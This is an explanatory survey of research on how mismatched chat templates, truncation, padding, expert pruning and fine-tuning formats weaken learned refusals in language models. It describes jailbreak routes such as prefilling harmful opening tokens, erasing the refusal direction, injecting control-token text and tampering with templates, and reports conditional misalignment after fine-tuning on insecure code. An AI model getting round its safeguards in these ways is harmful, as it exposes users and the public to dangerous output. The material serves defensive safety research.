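# Mismatches between training and deployment formatting as a source of safety failures

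## How a conversation becomes the tokens a model reads

A language model produces text by repeatedly extending a list of numbers, each of which stands for a token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one). At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the list. Chat assistants work the same way. The separate messages on a user's screen reach the model as one flat list, in which a few markers show where one speaker stops and the next begins.

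In safety training, developers train a chat model further on example conversations so that it refuses harmful requests and respects safety instructions. These examples normally share one exact arrangement of markers. Once the model is in use, other software prepares its input and may write different markers, split the text differently, cut off the beginning or mishandle the filler. Any such difference from the layout used in safety training is a format mismatch, and it can weaken or remove refusals even when the wording of the request is the same. Engineers call the general problem training-serving skew, and it predates chat models.

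### From messages to numbers

Suppose an operator, the company or person running a model, writes the system message "Answer briefly." A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. A user then types "What is rain?" The application stores the two messages as records, each with a role (system or user) and a content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library for running open models, starts from a list in this form.

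The chat template is a short program, supplied with the model, that turns this list of messages into the single text or token sequence the model reads. It writes markers around each message and names the speaker. Most of these markers are control tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary that mark structure and do not stand for words. Many libraries call them special tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common ones, including a start and an end for the whole sequence, a start for each speaker's turn, and a filler token. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) counted the control tokens that the templates of five open models write and found only four (Llama-3.1-8B) to 13 (Gemma-4-31B).

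The template ends with the generation prompt, which marks the start of the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Some models don't need a generation prompt, and for them the setting that adds one has no effect.

The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number. In an invented model, 0 is filler, 1 starts the sequence, 2 starts a turn, 3 ends a turn, and 4, 5 and 6 mark the system, user and assistant roles. Ordinary words and punctuation have higher numbers.

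| Stage | What the software holds |
|---|---|
| Messages | A system record, "Answer briefly.", and a user record, "What is rain?" |
| Chat template | sequence start, turn start, system role, "Answer briefly.", turn end, turn start, user role, "What is rain?", turn end, turn start, assistant role |
| Tokenizer | 1 2 4 310 871 13 3 2 5 420 57 964 19 3 2 6 |
| Truncation, limit of 20 tokens | No change: the list has 16 |
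| Padding to 19 tokens | 0 0 0 1 2 4 310 871 13 3 2 5 420 57 964 19 3 2 6 |
| Attention mask | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

Truncation means cutting tokens from an input that is too long. The example input fits within its limit, but with a limit of 12 the software would have to drop four tokens. If it cuts from the front, the list starts at 871, the token for "briefly", with no system role before it. If it cuts from the back, the input loses the question mark, the end of the user's turn and the whole generation prompt.

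Servers process several requests at once as a rectangular block of numbers, so the shorter lists need filler, called padding, to match the longest. A second list, the attention mask, marks which positions the model should ignore. Hugging Face's *Glossary* pads an eight-token sentence with eleven zeros to match a 19-token one, and the shorter sentence's mask has eight ones followed by eleven zeros. That example is for a model that does not write replies, and it puts the padding on the right. A chat model continues from the last position, so the invented example puts the padding on the left, which keeps the generation prompt at the end. According to Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation*, the library's tokenizer neither pads nor truncates by default, so both steps depend on settings that somebody chose.

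### The prompt formula

For a conversation with one user message and no system message, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the prompt as

x = b + r1 + m + e + b + r2

where + joins sequences end to end. The symbol b is the turn start, r1 the user role, m the user's message, e the turn end and r2 the assistant role. In the invented model b is 2, r1 is 5, m is 420 57 964 19, e is 3 and r2 is 6. The final b + r2 is the generation prompt. A system message adds one more turn of the same build in front, and many models want a sequence start before everything else.

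In the example, four of the 16 tokens come from the user's message and three from the operator's. The template adds the other nine. A format mismatch in the template changes some of the text around m, but not m itself.

Models fill in these symbols differently, as shown by the templates of five instruction-tuned models in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026). DeepSeek-7B-Chat labels the speakers with plain words and colons, so r1 and r2 are ordinary text, while Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps the user's message in bracketed tags. Even models fine-tuned from the same base model can use different formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Zephyr's developers used a different marker for each role. Hugging Face warns that the wrong control tokens would make the performance of either model "drastically worse".

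Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building and fine-tuning language models, distinguishes the system prompt from the template, a distinction operators often blur. The system prompt is content, and the template determines how that content and its role become tokens. Editing the system prompt changes one instruction, whereas switching the template can move the boundaries around every message. A person may find the output of both templates readable, but the model learned the meaning of its own control tokens during training, and another model's markers may mean nothing to it.

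Newer formats carry more than speaker labels. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a custom format, harmony, with five roles in a fixed order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking role. The format also assigns each of the model's own messages to a channel, which separates private reasoning and tool calls from the answer a user sees. The model can identify a message's rank and channel only from tokens in the list. If a serving program put the operator's rules in a user turn, the model would therefore receive the full text of those rules, but with only a user's authority.

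### How safety training uses the layout

A training example is a complete conversation, reply included. The same template lays it out, without a generation prompt at the end because the assistant's turn is already there. In safety training m is often a harmful request and the reply, y, is a refusal. Training adjusts the model so that this refusal becomes more probable given the prompt:

p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × p(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

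Here y1, y2 and so on are the tokens of the refusal. Each factor is conditioned on the whole prompt x, not on the request m alone.

*PsychoSafe* (2026), a project that trains models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, shows this in an actual recipe. Its 7,019 training pairs use the template of the Qwen models, with one user turn, one assistant turn and no system prompt. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

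L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all tokens before it)

and the sum runs over the N tokens of the reasoning and the reply. The recipe masks the chat-template tokens out of the sum, so the model gets no practice in producing them. They nevertheless stay in the input, as Raschka also stresses, and every prediction in the sum depends on them.

The text that precedes a refusal in training can differ between models even within one project. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used each model family's official template for safety fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 examples begin with a default system message that names the model and its maker, while the Llama-3-8B examples begin with the user's message. An operator who removes the system message from Qwen2.5 or adds one to Llama-3-8B is therefore using a format that was absent from this fine-tuning, though the model probably saw it in earlier training.

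The model has no built-in step that checks whether deployed input matches the training template. It accepts any list of valid token numbers that fits its length limit and returns probabilities for the next token. Jiang and colleagues point out that the format is a rule for the model to follow, but users need not follow it. How far a refusal learned with the training template carries over to an altered one depends on how closely the model has tied the refusal to the template's markers, so it has to be measured.

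Mismatches also tend to be hard to notice. OpenAI states that its gpt-oss models will not work correctly without the harmony format, but the failure seldom produces an error message. Raschka notes that a model can still answer under the wrong format, especially when the request is simple. The symptoms he lists include echoing the user, writing both sides of the conversation, ignoring the system message and stopping in the wrong place. An operator who tries three or four everyday questions could easily see none of these, and such questions do not test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

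### Who causes a mismatch, and where

It matters who made the change, because the remedies differ.

Operators often cause the mismatch by accident. In a typical mistake, which Hugging Face warns about, a program writes the template out as text and then sends that text to a tokenizer that adds a second start-of-sequence token. The invented list would then begin 1 1 2 4, and a person reading the decoded text could miss the extra token. Comparing the tokens from training with those from serving catches such errors, because nobody is trying to hide them.

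A user may also change the format on purpose. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine controls every symbol in the formula. Users of a hosted service have less control. OpenAI explains that people who reach gpt-oss through an API or a hosting provider do not handle the format, because the provider's software does. They still choose the message m, however, and a tokenizer may convert marker text inside it into real control tokens. A consistency check is not enough to protect against deliberate changes, so the operator also has to restrict what users can send or make sure the model still refuses in other layouts.

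People who fine-tune a model, convert it to a smaller format or republish it can also alter the template before the operator sees it, by mistake or on purpose. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted 3,130 distinct templates in one popular file format on Hugging Face's public hub in April 2026, and showed that a tampered template can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. An operator may therefore serve the file exactly as it arrived and still have the wrong layout, so the operator has to check the template against the original developer's version.

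Whoever causes it, a mismatch can enter at five places.

| Place | What it could look like in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Template | Another model's template writes the user role as ordinary text, so 5 never appears |
| Control tokens | The sequence start appears twice, or a 3 turns up in the middle of the user's message |
| Token boundaries | "rain" arrives as two tokens, 88 71, in place of 964 |
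| Length handling | The list begins at 871, and the system role is gone |
| Padding | The attention mask has ones over the three zeros, so the model treats filler as text |

Differences in token boundaries are the least visible of these mismatches. A tokenizer normally splits a given string one way, called its canonical tokenization, but other splits spell the same text. A person reading the text can't tell which split was used, but the model receives a different sequence of token IDs for each one.

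### Attack success rate

Most of the research reports its results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests × 100%

The same measure works when the cause is an accident rather than an attack. If a model answers 2 of 100 harmful requests under its own template and 30 under a faulty one, the fault has raised the rate by 28 percentage points.

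Such a comparison works only if everything else stays fixed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare rates that measure different things. Studies differ in the requests they use, in settings such as the system prompt and the randomness of the output, and in how they count attempts. A request that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, so a study that counts the best of ten tries will report a far higher rate for the same model than one that counts single tries.

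Each answer must also be judged harmful or harmless. The judge, as Chouldechova and colleagues call it, may be a person, another model or a simple search for set phrases. Jiang and colleagues used two judges on their results. One searches for stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts every answer without one as harmful. The other is a model trained to classify content. The phrase search is particularly weak for testing format mismatches, because a model under a broken template may just repeat the question or produce nonsense, and if the answer contains no stock refusal, it counts as a successful attack. A high attack success rate from this judge alone can therefore mean that the model has become dangerous or merely that it has stopped working.

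## Why learned refusals depend on the surrounding format

Whether a format mismatch affects a refusal depends on how information moves through the model from the request to the first token of the answer.

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), called an activation, for every token position and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information only from earlier positions to later ones. The model computes the next token from the vector at the last position. In the previous section's invented example, three template tokens follow the user's message: 3 (turn end), 2 (turn start) and 6 (assistant role). The 6 is in the last position, so any information about "What is rain?" that affects the first word of the answer has to reach it, either directly from the message or through the 3 and the 2. The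 template tokens before the message can't hold any information about it because they come first.

Many format mismatches affect the few template tokens just before the model's response. A wrong generation prompt replaces these tokens, a stray space after the prompt adds a new last position, and a faulty attention mask lets the last position attend to padding tokens.

### Safety information collects in the template tokens

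Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety-trained models rely too heavily on the information about the request held in the final template tokens. They call these tokens the "template region" and this reliance "template-anchored safety alignment". They studied six models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma-2 in two sizes, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length, so that length could not explain any difference in the results.

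They began by measuring how much weight each attention head, working at the last position, puts on the request and on the template region. For one head, the shift towards a region R is

shift(R) = average weight on R for harmful requests − average weight on R for harmless requests

In all six models, a group of attention heads shifted attention from the request to the template region when the request was harmful. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the word "tea" in a harmless question about green tea, but to the template's word "assistant" in a harmful request.

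Attention weights show where a head reads from, but the answer may not depend on it. To test that, Leong and colleagues used activation patching: they ran the model on a harmful request and overwrote some of its internal values with values recorded from a harmless one. They scored the result with a probe, a simple linear test on the vector at the last position, which told harmful from harmless inputs with an average accuracy of 98.7%. The effect of a patch is

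effect = (score after patching − harmful score) ÷ (harmless score − harmful score)

so 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the probe now gives the score of a harmless request.

Overwriting the template region in a small number of heads raised the effect substantially. Overwriting the request did little, and in most models the gap between the two stayed wide as the researchers patched more heads. Overwriting the request left the template region's original values in place, so any information already there about the harmful request still reached the last position. The request therefore still matters, but the judgement about it reaches the answer mainly through the template tokens.

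The same intervention works on whole replies. Leong and colleagues overwrote template-region values while the models answered harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, without changing the requests' wording. Attack success rates rose to match or exceed those of three established jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). The contrast was clearest on the two Llama-3 models, which had resisted some of those jailbreaks well, and Leong and colleagues suspect that apparently stronger safety training may rely more on the shortcut. The experiment shows how much refusals depend on the values in the template region. But it required access to the model's internals and never changed the template text, so operators still have to measure refusal rates under a wrong template directly.

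The proposed remedy is to detach the safety decision from the template. Leong and colleagues built a probe from template positions, and a version taken from the middle layers could also recognise harmful text in the first 50 tokens of a reply. Software can therefore apply the probe to each new token and, when the score passes a threshold, add the probe's "harmful" vector to the activations to trigger a refusal mid-answer. This method had a large effect on three kinds of jailbreak.

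| Model | Jailbreak | Attack success rate, ordinary | Attack success rate, detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Hand-written prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Machine-generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Request reworded by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hand-written prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Machine-generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
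| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Request reworded by another model | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These jailbreaks change the request but not the template, so the figures don't measure how well the monitor works when the template is wrong. The method also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still has the original shortcut when someone serves it without the monitor.

### A few opening tokens carry most of the refusal

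A faulty judgement at the last prompt position does more damage because the model often doesn't correct itself a sentence later. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the output. They call this shallow safety alignment.

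On a test set of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Researchers then took the base models, which had no safety training, and forced their answers to begin with such phrases. The base Llama-2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time with no forced opening, 16.4% after "I cannot" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base Gemma, the rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. A model trained only on ordinary text already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its result by making a few opening words likely.

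To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base models at every position k of a set of harmful answers:

D(k) = KL( p_safe(next token | x, y1 … yk−1) ‖ p_base(next token | x, y1 … yk−1) )

Here x is the prompt and y1 to yk−1 are the answer's tokens so far. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. D(k) was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

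Qi and colleagues trace this to the way developers train refusals. Nobody naturally writes an example answer that starts to help with a crime and then declines. In reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, nearly all answers to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, so the model gets almost no practice at refusing after it has started to help.

A small shift at the first token can therefore decide the whole answer. Suppose an invented model has only two possible openings, one refusing and one complying, and the refusal leads by a score of g. Then

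p(refusal) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g))

With g = 2.2, the model refuses 90% of the time. If a format mismatch lowers g by 3, it refuses 31% of the time. On a server that always picks the most likely token, the same change takes the model from always refusing this request to never refusing it.

Later papers, including *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, found the same concentration at the start of the answer. Newer models have it too. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and refusal rates dropped from about 100% to below 10% on models that included OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but still refused less than 25% of the time after 100 such tokens.

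The opening tokens of refusals are also very uniform. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests. All of its refusals began with "I", 96% with "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% with "I apologize". They call such openings safety trigger tokens. Many helpful answers also begin with "I", but according to Gu and colleagues the token triggers the learned refusal only in combination with a harmful request.

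One defence collects a model's refusals, counts how often each first token occurs, and uses those frequencies to sample the first token of every answer. The model writes the rest as usual. This substantially reduced harmful output across eight jailbreaks and four models while leaving ordinary answers usable. The large effect of a single token is consistent with the finding of Qi and colleagues, and it suggests that even a small disturbance from a format mismatch may be enough to weaken refusals.

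### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a quantity inside the model that tracks whether it is about to refuse. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each template token after the instruction, and in each layer, they took the difference between the average activations:

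r = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

The refusal direction, r, is a vector that defines an axis. Activations that lead to a refusal lie towards one end, and activations that lead to an answer lie towards the other. Each combination of layer and template token gives a candidate for r, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on separate test instructions.

They then tested whether the axis affects refusal. When they erased each activation's component along r, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

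A single prompt's place on the axis is the cosine of the angle between its activation h and r:

s = (h · r) ÷ (|h| × |r|)

*Forcing a Letter* uses this measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

 

The main result of *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) is that making a model answer with a single letter suppresses refusal. This fits the shallow account, because a one-letter answer has no room for the opening words of a refusal. The study measures s at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but five tokens from the end in Llama-3.1-8B, where the template normally has its end-of-turn marker. The same error in a generation prompt could therefore disturb one model's refusals more than another's.

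### The same shift without a change of format

If a format mismatch removes refusals by pushing the last prompt position towards the harmless end of the axis, other disturbances should be able to do the same. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, November 2026) documents one such disturbance in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The disturbance comes from running fewer experts per token, which an operator can do to speed up the model, often with a one-line setting. This leaves the template and the prompt unchanged.

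One experiment used 472 harmful requests, wrapped in a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. When Qwen1.5-MoE ran with about two thirds of its usual experts, the attack success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. It rose by 9.5 percentage points on OLMoE and by 6.6 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points. General damage to the model is a poor explanation for the increase, because a compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy but gave fewer harmful answers.

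On Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 answers turned from safe to harmful, and 92 of them differed from the original answer at the first token. The vector at the last prompt token had moved along the refusal direction towards the harmless side. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues moved it back, the increase in harmful answers that arose at the first token fell by 97% on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE. Moving it in random directions had no such effect. Applying the original shift to the unmodified models reproduced 100% and 75% of the increase, respectively. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers could remove or reproduce most of the increase by moving the vector along one direction.

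A repair called SafeStart runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight answer tokens, and cuts experts only after that. It brought the change in attack success rate to between −2.1 and +1.3 points on the three affected models, across three ways of cutting experts.

The pattern has exceptions. On OLMoE, almost the whole increase came from prompt tokens before the last one, and on another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the increase did not come from the first token. Six of the nine models showed no significant rise at this setting, and Qwen3-30B became slightly safer. Without the jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change. The effects of format mismatches may well be just as uneven, harmless on most models and on plain requests but serious on a few models when a user is already attempting a jailbreak.

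### Evidence that the template is only part of the explanation

One could argue almost the opposite, that an aligned model's tendency to refuse depends little on its template. On this view, the model has learned which requests are harmful, and the template tokens merely come before the answer.

Refusing a harmful request seems to depend much more on the closing template tokens than recognising the harm does. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work in which Zhao and colleagues found two separate internal directions, one that tracks harmfulness and appears at the instruction itself, and another that tracks refusal and appears at the tokens after the instruction. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the internal sign of harmfulness remains.

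Zhang and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They inserted the assistant header, the part of the template that opens the assistant's turn, into the middle of harmful answers. Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. A linear probe on the header's activations separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in several model families. When they tried other tokens in the same place on Llama-3.1-8B, a single header marker, or just the word "assistant", gave a much clearer signal than a line break. Each token followed the same text, so the difference depends on the particular token and not on position alone.

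Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations overlapped in Llama-3.1-8B's activations directly after the prompt, before any answer, whereas Leong and colleagues' probe separated them almost perfectly at that point. Most of this difference probably comes from the test data. Zhang and colleagues used real chats and disguised harmful requests, while Leong and colleagues used plainly worded ones. The template tokens may encode harmfulness less clearly when a request is disguised.

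The single axis is also a simplification. In 2025 work that *Minionese* describes, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each, although refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks a model can't do. A mismatch could therefore weaken some kinds of refusal but not others, and a test with one kind of harmful request could miss it.

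Refusals can also depend on text that comes before the request. Some refusals survived when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 models, and these depended on the system message. The attack success rate for Llama-2-7B was 22.6% with the default system message and 79.9% without it, and for Llama-2-70B it was 4.4% and 62.9%. Llama-2's system message contains safety rules, but further analysis suggested that its wording does not fully explain the gap. The rate for Qwen-7B barely changed, at 79.2% with the system message and 74.8% without it.

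A larger gap in the argument for anchoring is that Leong and colleagues kept the correct template in place throughout. Patching shows which route the information takes when the template is present, but not what happens when it is missing. Without its usual markers, a model might gather the same information in whatever tokens come last.

### Anchored in the template, or weaker outside it

Two explanations remain open when refusals fail under a wrong template. One is that the model needs particular template markers to go from recognising harm to refusing, so refusals fail without them even though the rest of the model works. The other is that an unfamiliar layout weakens everything the model learned in chat training, including refusals. A higher attack success rate is consistent with both, but other measurements, taken on one model under the right and the wrong template, would distinguish them.

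| What to measure | If refusals are anchored | If refusals are only weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests, and quality of answers to harmless ones | Refusals fall much further than quality | Both fall together |
| Sign of harmfulness at the request's own tokens | Stays about the same | Weakens as well |
| Effect of moving the last prompt token back along the refusal direction | Most refusals return | Few refusals return |
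| Similar-sized changes to the markers before and after the request | Changes after the request do far more damage | The damage is similar |

If a model's refusals are anchored, an operator could miss the problem, because the model could pass every quality check under the wrong template and still answer harmful requests. If the refusals were merely weaker, everyday answers would also be worse, and somebody would probably notice. The line-break comparison favours anchoring, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhao and colleagues' two directions suggest that anchoring applies to the act of refusing more than to the recognition of harm. Llama-2 and Qwen reacted so differently to a missing system message that a result for one model family should not be assumed to hold for another.

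## Choosing a template when fine-tuning, distilling or repairing a model

When developers fine-tune a chat model for a task, distil it into a smaller model, or try to repair refusals that earlier training damaged, they choose a template for the new training examples and a template for the finished model. The usual advice is to use the same template for both, because a model tends to perform a task best in the template it was trained with. But if the model's refusals depend on particular template tokens, training on examples that contain those tokens can change the refusals too.

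### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a harmless set of grade-school maths problems. They repeated the training with several templates and tested each model under all of them. The plain template puts the user's message between Llama 2's own bracketed tags. The Alpaca template uses the same tags but adds a fixed introduction and headings from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The safety template adds a safety prompt to the plain one, which is a system message that tells the model to be helpful while being safe.

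In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, and the number after it is the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success, so the rates exclude partly harmful answers.

| Fine-tuned with | Tested with plain template | Tested with Alpaca template | Tested with safety template |
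|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 20.3 / 2.8 | 20.6 / 4.8 | 6.5 / 0.0 |
| Plain template | 33.4 / 11.0 | 24.7 / 20.5 | 30.0 / 1.1 |
| Alpaca template | 15.6 / 8.1 | 33.1 / 46.4 | 21.8 / 1.0 |
| Safety template | 31.6 / 6.8 | 31.0 / 18.9 | 33.5 / 18.1 |

Whenever the training and test templates matched, the model got better at maths and less safe. It gave unsafe responses more often with the safety template than with the plain one (18.1% against 11.0%), although every training example had included a request to be safe. Leaving that request out at test time lowered the rate to 6.8%.

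The best combination was to train with the plain template and deploy with the safety prompt, a rule that Lyu and colleagues call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". It produced 87% of the gain in maths that came from using the safety template throughout, but only 6% of the rise in attack success.

A mismatch alone doesn't help. The model trained with the plain template answered more harmful requests under the Alpaca template than under its own. Swapping one safety prompt for another also worked poorly. The model trained with the Llama prompt answered 6.9% of harmful requests under Self-Reminder, which places safety instructions before and after the user's message, and the opposite switch gave 10.1%. The model trained with the plain template answered 0.2% under Self-Reminder. The benefit seems to depend on never pairing a safety prompt with ordinary task answers during fine-tuning.

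The rule also helped other models, though less completely. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate was 4.5% with the rule and 27.0% with the safety template throughout. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 19.0% and 48.0%, but the model's rate with a safety prompt before fine-tuning was 4.5%, so much of the damage remained. In a single run with Llama 2 on OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions, the rates were 2.5% and 21.5%.

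Developers can also stop training early, but this gave a worse trade-off between maths performance and safety than the rule did. Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the training data cut attack success under the matched safety template from 15.8% to 2.5%. Those requests resembled the test requests, however, so Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 new ones that begin like a maths problem and end with a harmful request. The model trained with the added safety examples still failed on 12% of these under the matched safety template and 4% under the rule.

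These models are from 2023, but the problem persists in newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B after training on GSM8K. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), Qwen-3.5-4B's harmfulness score rose from 0.350 to 0.637 after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and its accuracy on the task from 17% to 63%.

### Why a deliberate mismatch can help

Lyu and colleagues hypothesize that training a model on a task with one template may "overload" its behaviour under that template, so that answering the task displaces all its other behaviour, including refusals. Under a second template, the model can use the new skill and still follow the safety instructions. They say they don't know what mechanism would produce this.

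*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) helps explain why training on harmless answers does damage. The experiment used 100 harmless instructions, reworded so that an aligned model refused them more or less often, from 6% of the time in the mildest set to 88% in the strongest. Every version of an instruction had the same harmless answer. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness scores of the models trained on the mildest and strongest sets differed by 0.96 points. Training on the original wording left the score almost unchanged, at 1.00 against 1.01. The damage therefore seems to come from training the model to answer where it was inclined to refuse. A safety prompt probably strengthens that inclination on every training example, which would explain why training with one did more damage than training with the plain template.

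*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested a related technique that reverses the arrangement by adding a system prompt that asks for an unwanted trait during training and removing it at test time. In a toy example, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and tested without it wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

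Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models how far a change learned in one context carries over to another. In simplified form,

change in the test context = k × change in the training context

where k often lies between 0 and 1. Lyu and colleagues' rule works when k is large for the skill and small for the loss of refusals. No one can read either value off the training data, so a developer has to measure both.

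Behavior that doesn't carry over to a different template is still in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. Similarly, the Llama 2 model that looked safe with its safety prompt answered 11.0% of harmful requests without it. Operators do drop such prompts. Meta removed the default safety prompt from the official Llama 2 code after launch, trading some safety for helpfulness.

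That risk led Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, to do the opposite of Lyu and colleagues. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a safety prompt and tested it without one, because users of an open model may never add it. The measured rate of unsafe output fell, and the model largely kept its accuracy in maths. The two methods are compatible because they train different things. Lyu and colleagues trained on maths and wanted to limit the side effect to the training format, whereas Latif and colleagues rewarded refusals and wanted them to persist without the safety prompt. Using that prompt during training made refusals common enough for the reward to reinforce them.

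### Distilling a model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It often weakens refusals. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), simple distillation meant to improve reasoning reduced safety whether or not the student reasoned at length before answering.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, asked how much of this depends on the template. They used three pairs of chat models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, and about 11,400 harmless instructions. Their loss was

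L = (1 − α) × L_CE + α × L_KD

L_CE is the ordinary loss on the reference answer, L_KD measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the teacher's, and α was 0.5. Each student had two versions, one trained with the model's native chat template and the other on plain text with headings and no control tokens.

They then tested all the students with the native template. Each cell below gives the attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, followed by a quality score that measures how closely the wording of ordinary answers matches reference answers.

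| Student | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 / 12.2 / 19.8 | 27.4 / 29.8 / 24.8 | 30.9 / 39.8 / 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0 / 11.6 / 22.4 | 19.2 / 14.3 / 23.6 | 51.4 / 19.6 / 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3 / 17.7 / 22.5 | 34.9 / 17.8 / 24.0 | 41.0 / 30.8 / 29.0 |

The chat template led to more harmful answers than plain text in every comparison. It also changed the refusal direction in the students' activations more. The cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-template distillation, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-text distillation. The template also mattered in ordinary fine-tuning of a larger model. Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4% with the chat template, but only to 12.6% with plain text.

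Plain text's apparent safety advantage came with much smaller quality gains. Under the native template, the plain-text Gemma student gained only 16% as much quality as the chat-template one, and the Qwen student 23%. Plain-text training may have protected refusals largely by changing little about how the model behaves under its chat template. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-text Llama student had lower quality than a Llama model fine-tuned with the chat template and no teacher, yet gave more harmful answers on HarmBench (29.8% against 22.5%). This is weak evidence because it is a single comparison, and with two other distillation losses the plain-text Llama student stayed at about 12.5% on HarmBench.

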